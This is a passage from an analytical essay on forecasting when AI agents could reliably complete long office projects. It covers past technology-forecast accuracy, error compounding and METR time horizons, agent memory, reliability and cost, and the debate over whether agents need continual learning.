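Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as expecting 90% to 95% of their hundred predictions to come true, though he admits the book is ambiguous about how firmly they meant this. If they gave each prediction 90%, their Brier score would be about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

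About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to long-running trends already visible in 1967, as computing became steadily more capable and cheaper. Such a trend also makes a combination of advances more likely, because cheaper electronics could improve the computer, the satellite and the home receiver together. Albright's result fits the idea that advances with a shared cause tend to arrive together, though it doesn't test it directly.

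Two later studies scored other collections of forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared the accuracy of forecasts by method, time horizon and seven other attributes. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 predictions made in the 1990s, most of them for 2020.

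| Study | Forecasts | Overall or by horizon | By field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% accurate | Computers and communication about 80%, others below about 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts from many sources | 38–39% successful up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that | Computers and robots more accurate than other fields |
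| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted in the 1990s | Average score 0.76 out of 1 | Information technologies 0.87, physical ones 0.65 |

The gap between 14% and 0.76 comes at least partly from different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if it was off by no more than 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a forecast made in 2016 for 2021 would have to come true within a year and a half of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, was selling it or was using it experimentally. By that standard, Google's ride through Austin in 2015 might already count as the arrival of the driverless car. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and included predictions from a novel.

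Fye and colleagues' most useful result for choosing a method is that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at some point, while quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were best at predicting the date. A forecaster could ask specialists whether an office agent needs some new kind of memory, and use measured trends to estimate when it will be good enough. Forecasts were also as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is some evidence against the common belief that new technology always takes longer than people expect.

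A larger report behind this study, prepared for the US Defense Department in 2012, found that six of eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. The analysts couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and time horizon left most of the variation in success unexplained.

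These comparisons between methods are weaker than they look because the methods weren't assigned at random. People may use trends for easier questions, such as the speed of computers, where good data exist. Muehlhauser (2019) raises this problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and adds that old forecasts rarely state a probability, many are too vague to score, and there is usually no simple baseline to compare them with. He is also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as a baseline.

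A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend as much on who scores the predictions as on who made them. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of his predictions, but Luu checked the same list in *Futurist predictions* and got 7%. Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for applying exponential growth to nearly everything, including human life expectancy, which was rising much more slowly than his forecasts assumed. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends, but they can only do this where someone has measured a trend.

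Luu found that people with detailed knowledge of a field did better than people with one big idea, but chose the successful forecasters from memory, so selection is a problem too. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to avoid this problem by choosing three science-fiction writers famous for their stories and having researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time. Most of the predictions were about events at least thirty years ahead.

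Such figures mean little unless we know roughly how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov than by Clarke, despite their similar hit rates, because Asimov's correct predictions were less obvious. In Luu's comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

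## Whether the abilities that agents need have improved together

Forecasters can check whether memory, tool use, error recovery and price have improved together, because AI developers have published dated benchmark scores for years. The futurists of 1967 had no regular measurements for most of the technologies they predicted. Benchmark scores are still easy to misread, because a small change in one ability can make a large difference to performance on a long task.

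### Errors and repairs in a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Someone watching either agent for 20 steps would probably see no errors.

An agent that stays at 99% accuracy but repairs nine in ten of its errors leaves only one step in a thousand wrong, so it also completes the task 90% of the time. In the 200-step supplier review, the same repairs raise the chance of success from 13% to 82%, just above the required 80%. Error recovery can therefore make up for lower accuracy, and a forecaster who lists near-perfect accuracy and good recovery as separate requirements overstates what the task needs.

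Repairs help only if the agent leaves its correct work alone. If it also spoils one correct step in a thousand while checking, its chance of completing the 100-step task falls from 90% to 82%. Earlier models had this problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

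Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest task an agent can complete if it never repairs anything:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent must have a 50% chance of completing a whole task, it can manage 69 steps when it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and 693 steps when that chance is 99.9%. The extra 0.9 percentage points of accuracy make the longest task it can manage ten times longer. This fits what METR observed in early 2025, when agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

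### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an agent's error rate halves every year, and the agent doesn't repair its errors.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of completing a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 78% |

The agent improved at the same rate throughout, but a forecaster who saw only the last column would think that it had made no progress by year 1 and then improved dramatically soon afterwards.

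An agent might need four abilities to complete a project, each of which fails independently of the others. If all four go from holding up on 50% of projects to 95%, the agent's success rate rises from 6% to 81%. If one of them stays at 50%, the success rate reaches only 43%, so one lagging ability can hide most of the progress in the others.

Researchers have argued about whether jumps in AI abilities are real or come from the way tests are scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. For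 example, if a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in arithmetic mostly disappeared.

The scoring rule doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance, even under smoother scoring, until their general ability to predict text passed a certain level.

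A company that orders a supplier review judges it by the strict rule, so the jump is real for that company. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a forecaster who measures partial success can often anticipate the jump, if someone has published the partial scores.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's tasks don't come divided into equal steps, but they do have human completion times. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

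P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

As before, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was over 20%.

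Later data do not fit a constant failure rate well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an analysis by Hamilton, which found that leading models' success, like people's, falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies, though the difference is smaller for models. Ord has since concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

OpenAI's internal figures show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that staff delegated to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main ones. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because the longer tasks are twice as long, a constant failure rate implies a success rate of only about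 21% on them. In March, agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant failure rate implies about 5%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents succeed on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, so this pattern doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes within a task. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. If it had the same half-life on every task and still succeeded on 73% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on only 28% of four-hour tasks and less than 1% of sixteen-hour tasks.

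Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR usually uses can't distinguish between these explanations, however good the data, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row on a task is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The ordinary horizon should therefore be four times as long as the horizon for four straight successes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which it was only about 2.4 times as long.

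This suggests that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of what the curves seemed to show. For five leading models in METR's original set of tasks, Zhao could reject both a constant and a falling rate, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Alternatively, human time may only roughly indicate how hard a task is for AI. If an agent nearly always solves some four-hour tasks and nearly always fails others, repeating a run will rarely change the result. METR's runs fit this pattern, with 83% of agent-task pairs giving the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

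Controlled experiments avoid the problem because researchers can make the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total for a series of words. The models already had the plan and the facts, so the test measured only whether they could keep carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the runs got longer, partly because models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Bigger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not have it. The best of these, GPT-5, carried out more than a thousand steps in one turn.

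The calculations above are simple because they assume that errors are independent. The experiment is a reason to be careful with that assumption, although adding numbers is very different from reviewing suppliers. An agent that misreads one contract may treat its own summary as evidence when it reads the next.

### How far reliability trails behind length

The ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons measures how much shorter tasks have to be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had nearly the same doubling time. The table uses METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5 as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

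| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

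Until 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons grew together. By METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon was more than six times as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two and a half times as long.

Part of this widening came from the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks lengthened its 50% horizon and shortened its 80% horizon. A few badly designed short tasks could have that effect. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to how an analyst treats tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty. Zhao cites a reanalysis by Moss in which this choice changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

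But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also wide on OpenAI's internal work. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of at least a couple of hours, roughly ten or more times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes that Naam reports. The months and methods differ, but the gap is too large for METR's short tasks to be the only explanation.

To complete a month of office work eight times in ten, an agent needs an 80% horizon of 160 hours. If the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, as a constant failure rate implies, it has to reach about 500 hours. If the ratio is 14, it has to reach about 2,200 hours. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, software agents would reach 500 hours in December 2027 and 2,200 hours in August 2028. A forecaster who considered only the 50% horizon would predict June 2027, when it would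 reach 160 hours.

Even 80% reliability is too low for some jobs, such as running a payroll. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured this.

### Memory and tool use

In 2024, commercial chat assistants were poor at remembering facts across conversations. Wu and colleagues found in *LongMemEval* that the assistants' accuracy fell by about 30% when they had to retain facts through long interactions. Most memory tests of this kind check only whether a system can answer a question, but an office agent also has to act on what it remembers.

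*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents with and without memory in simulated customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In an early session, a user might agree on a partial refund but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay the right amount, which was recorded only in its memory. Agents never succeeded without memory, but with one of five memory systems they succeeded on 55% to 100% of the simplest tasks.

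Agents had more trouble with facts that had changed. When a user had revised the refund, a memory system that searched old notes often returned both amounts without showing which was newer. In the first round of tests, agents using this kind of memory succeeded half the time. The correct amount was among the notes in 55 cases, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. Agents whose memory overwrote the old value succeeded 70% to 100% of the time.

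The models were small or a year old by then, although a check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found the same pattern. I think the experiment shows that "memory" is several enablers. The system has to store the fact, replace it when it changes, find it again, and get the model to act on it. In two of the three settings, switching to a better version of the same type of memory system raised success on changed facts from 0% to 100%, with no change to the model. Forecasters who expect memory to improve only when models do may therefore be surprised by gains from better ways of writing notes.

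Tool use has the clearest series of scores. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on operating ordinary desktop programs, such as spreadsheets and web browsers. At first, the best agent completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. On a corrected version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73% in February 2026.

Researchers then moved to a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. These tasks are harder than the ones behind February's 73%, so a chart that combined the two scores would hide seven months of progress.

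### Succeeding every time and recovering from mistakes

A company that runs the same kind of review every year cares whether the agent succeeds each time. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tests this kind of reliability in agents that serve simulated customers and have to follow set policies. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

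That result was discouraging for anyone who wanted an agent to handle refunds. Yet eight successes in a row would have been even rarer, at only 2%, if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent. Much of the unreliability was therefore concentrated in particular tasks. This is easier for the company to manage than random failure, because it can learn which requests to keep away from the agent. But it also means that running a supplier review eight times and keeping the best result would help less than if failures were random.

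Scores for a single attempt rose quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 completed 97% of the telephone-support tasks in the test's successor, which had been released two months earlier. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its measures of reliability included whether repeated runs agree and whether a model's confidence matches its results.

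Nobody has measured error recovery on one scale from 2024 to 2026, so the evidence comes from separate studies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, about a year later. This is progress on the easiest kind of recovery, in which the computer returns an error message.

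Recovery is much harder when no message appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistakes in a model's own earlier output and in the user's request. Fourteen models without built-in reasoning failed to correct about 64% of the mistakes in their own output that they could correct in the user's request. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the difference, so the models had the ability but weren't using it. Wang and colleagues found much the same in teams of agents.

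### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Price has improved fastest of the four enablers. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had been falling about fortyfold a year. Across several benchmarks and levels of performance, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. Lifland's and FutureSearch's figures, fiftyfold and tenfold, are both within this range, but they led to different dates for the superhuman coder.

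The cost of solving harder problems has also fallen. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly a 400-fold reduction, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

These figures hold performance fixed, but companies usually buy the best agent they can get and give it more to do. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. That works out to roughly $53 per hour of agent work, nine times the hourly cost of a single thread of GPT-6 Astra, which is just under $6. Although this calculation mixes a median with an average, it suggests that serious work costs far more than the simplest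 hourly calculation implies, perhaps because agents reread long records and start helpers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

At $53 an hour, 160 hours of agent time would cost about $8,500. That is probably more than a skilled employee earns in a month in many countries, though an agent may need far fewer hours than a person. Agents therefore now seem cheap enough for short, routine work, but they might still be too expensive for the supplier review if they need a lot of computing to be reliable.

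### One factor behind many scores

All these abilities improved between 2024 and 2026. Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, which may help a forecaster judge how strongly the abilities depend on one another. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of models on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%. Its method could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from weaker models' results and simple tests that involved no agents.

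The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a common factor from the start. It gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare an early model with a recent one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula cannot represent a model that is good at using tools but bad at memory, so any such unevenness appears as error in the predictions.

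In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Burnham found a second factor in benchmark scores, besides general capability, that mostly separated Anthropic's models from others. Relative to their general capability, the Claude models were unusually good at working as agents and unusually weak at vision and mathematics. One company's development choices were enough to make these abilities diverge.

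A large common factor is also weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. If release date accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two abilities and the rest is unrelated, their scores will have a correlation of 0.9. That could happen because one cause, such as larger training runs, improved both, or because two separate teams each made steady progress for their own reasons. The forecaster needs to know which, because only a shared cause makes the two abilities likely to speed up or stall together.

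Changes of pace are more informative. Epoch found that its index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Developers were then starting to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which would explain both changes. I think this is the best evidence that some of the abilities that agents need improve together. However, programming makes up a large part of both measures, and the flat stretch that Fithian found in METR's scale may exaggerate the change in horizons.

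The common factor also explains less when comparing kinds of work than when comparing models. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that serves its models. The same agents produced both results, with the same memory and at the same prices. A supplier review includes both kinds of work, and its success depends more on the second kind.

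### Whole jobs and the enabler that lags

Tests of whole jobs show how much these differences matter. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and data analysis. Half had taken more than about eleven hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

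For a project of eleven and a half hours, Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, gives GPT-5 about a 3% chance of success, while METR's flatter curve gives about 21%. Ord's figure is close to the real result, but the agreement may well be a coincidence, because judges most often rejected work for poor quality and many projects needed visual skills that METR's tasks don't test.

Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to how they perform in late 2026. But the newer models in Hong's test still fell short of an employee's standard.

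Error recovery now seems to be the enabler furthest behind, at least for work in which nothing tells the agent that it has made a mistake. Prices have fallen by large factors, agents operate ordinary software about as well as people on the original OSWorld, and better note-keeping can fix some memory problems. But Wang and colleagues describe failures in which agents had the evidence and the tools and carried on regardless. This lag may also persist because of missing feedback, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. For example, it may take a week and two phone calls to find out whether a supplier's odd figure is a typing error or a real price rise.

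I hold this view with moderate confidence, since error recovery is also the enabler with the worst data. Saturated tests also make the abilities harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of hacking skills, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated within weeks of its release. When researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one, the ability with the newest test looks like the weakest. It is safer to compare results from the same real projects, with a record of which failure stopped each one. Companies that use agents have far more of these results than they publish.

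## Whether the listed requirements are really required

Poor error recovery delays the supplier-review agent only if the agent needs good error recovery. The same goes for every other item on the list, and the list may also be incomplete. The forecast will be too low if it includes a step developers can bypass, and too high if it omits something the agent needs.

The most disputed candidate is *continual learning*, or lasting improvement from experience on the job. An employee who does the supplier review every year learns which suppliers round their figures and how the finance director likes the summary. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same after release, so an agent without useful notes starts its tenth review no better at the task than when it started its first. The four enablers include memory for instructions and facts but not this kind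 of improvement, so a forecaster must decide whether to add a fifth.

### One route is enough

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists tend to pick one design and look for a way it could fail. That helps engineers improve the design, but anyone forecasting whether people will reach the goal within ten years has to consider other designs too, because engineers can replace the part that fails or stop needing it. If a virtual reality headset needs more pixels than a graphics chip can draw in time, it can track the wearer's eyes and draw only the part of the picture they are looking at in full detail. When vacuum tubes could not shrink any further, engineers replaced them with transistors, and computers kept shrinking.

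Suppose a forecaster gives the four original enablers a 40% chance of all arriving by the end of 2027, as in the example with fast and slow worlds, and thinks continual learning would then have a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 20%. But if developers would have a 70% chance of finding a way round continual learning when it was missing, the last factor should be:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

The forecast then rises to 34%.

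That 70% depends on how the possible substitutes are related. If there are three independent substitutes, each with a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If all three would fail for the same reason, that chance stays at 40%. Shared causes make it more likely that several required advances all arrive, but less likely that at least one of several substitutes works.

Gwern accepts that some steps are unavoidable. A law of physics may rule out every design, or there may be only one workable method. For example, one proposed way to produce improved human genomes requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations. Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Scientists have many ways to assemble a genome from scratch, so Gwern expected that approach to win despite starting later.

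Most of Gwern's examples are technologies that worked, which makes workarounds look easier to find than they are. Finding one also takes time. Gwern treats a twenty-year error in timing as minor, which is reasonable when asking whether something will ever happen but doesn't much help a company that wants an agent by the end of 2027.

### The argument that agents must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. Human editors had started out worse at some of this but kept noticing small things about what the audience liked, while the models never improved, however much feedback they got.

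Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough. Similarly, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for it. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

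The essay also gave dates at which Patel would take an even bet. The dates were 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices, and 2032 for AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. The tax work would take about a week and closely resembles the supplier review. So even Patel expected an agent to manage this kind of project about four years before it could learn like an employee.

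Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led AI at Tesla, was more pessimistic about agents in general. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents could not yet replace an employee or intern because they lacked intelligence, the ability to handle different kinds of input, skill with computers, and continual learning. He expected fixing all this to take about ten years. When Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty, Karpathy gave a holistic judgment based on some fifteen years of watching predictions succeed and fail, saying "it just feels like a decade to me".

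Others disagreed about how much continual learning mattered. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sided with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a podcast episode, argues instead that continual learning doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress and would eventually lead to a new type of AI.

Replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could in principle do the same. AI was worse at this, he said, because it judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each example. He thought developers could compensate with far more practice data than any person gets, and by training a model once and running many copies. He guessed that AI would automate AI research before it matched the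 best people at learning on the job.

### What developers have used instead

Longer contexts are the simplest substitute. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for a version of Meta's Llama 3. Its weights store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working record of a session grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. This helps explain why a model can adapt to a user's style during a session and lose that adaptation when the session ends.

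Written notes carry some of that over, if the model chooses them well. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model saved 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model recorded plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see.

The agent must also retrieve the right note. Lorica describes another system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six notes before seeing each task. When a puzzle came back, the system retrieved its rule in only 40 of 154 cases. A better search could fix this without any change to the model.

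Bad notes can be worse than none. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that kept adding notes scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31. Replacing the old note with the newest one didn't help in this test, although it had worked well for Mishra and Mishra.

Developers can also train a model to use notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes giving a model a fixed set of good notes and then training it by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models did better than leading models given the same notes. The gains lasted when the notes changed. Engram works on AI memory and has an interest in this result, but the result exposes a weakness in Patel's saxophone comparison, because the students had never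 practised, whereas these models had practised with notes much like the ones they would be given.

A similar kind of training may help agents that run for weeks. Standard tests reset the software environment after each task. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable without these resets. Training on sequences of tasks improved their reliability, including in situations they hadn't trained on. An agent working through a month-long review would also have no resets, so its scores on separate tasks may overstate how well it would do.

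Teams of agents offer a different route, because many attempts at once can replace one worker's growing experience. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a computer can check a proof, so a team can tell which attempts to build on. Office work may have no such check, so thirty agents may all accept the same wrong invoice.

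Programming is the best evidence that these substitutes can be enough. Three months after calling useful agents a decade away, Karpathy was writing most of his code by giving agents instructions in English. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. They still lacked continual learning, which was on his list of requirements. This doesn't refute his forecast, which was about something like a general employee, but it shows that one valuable kind of agent could work without continual learning.

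Patel had partly expected this. In 2025 he wrote that summaries would be brittle outside software engineering, where much of the work is already text. In August 2026 he repeated the saxophone argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, and still thought AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people by passing notes between sessions. The supplier review falls somewhere between programming and playing the saxophone, because contracts and comments are text, but a purchasing manager's sense of which supplier is bluffing may never have been written down.

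### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil didn't

Patel (2026) announced a much shorter timeline on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

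Progress in mathematics was a major reason to doubt the listed requirements. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or discovering new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. Anyone who had listed them as requirements for solving such problems would have been wrong.

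Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because laboratories mostly need methods that produce measurable gains rather than new theory. Persistence and wide reading can help a lot in finding them. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

Patel also saw signs that automation had begun. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% by use of coding agents went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. By August, according to Anthropic, Claude was leading over 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. These figures measure how much work laboratories hand over to AI, and are weaker evidence of how much faster the laboratories make discoveries.

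In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models' weak learning still holds them back in most jobs, so he has not concluded that continual learning is unnecessary. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and expects this to produce more general abilities. An *AI 2027* co-author had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay, predicting that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028 because AI would speed up the research needed.

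Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, thinks the hard part is turning a vague goal into something a model can practise on without cheating. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped run, in which better training data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and from artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. His answer is reasonable for general ability, but it leaves open where an AI would practise skills such as calming an angry supplier.

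Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off very rapid progress through better software alone within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel's route works only if better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it can do so for long, so his list of requirements is in effect longer than Patel's. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a similar argument from history, that the Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

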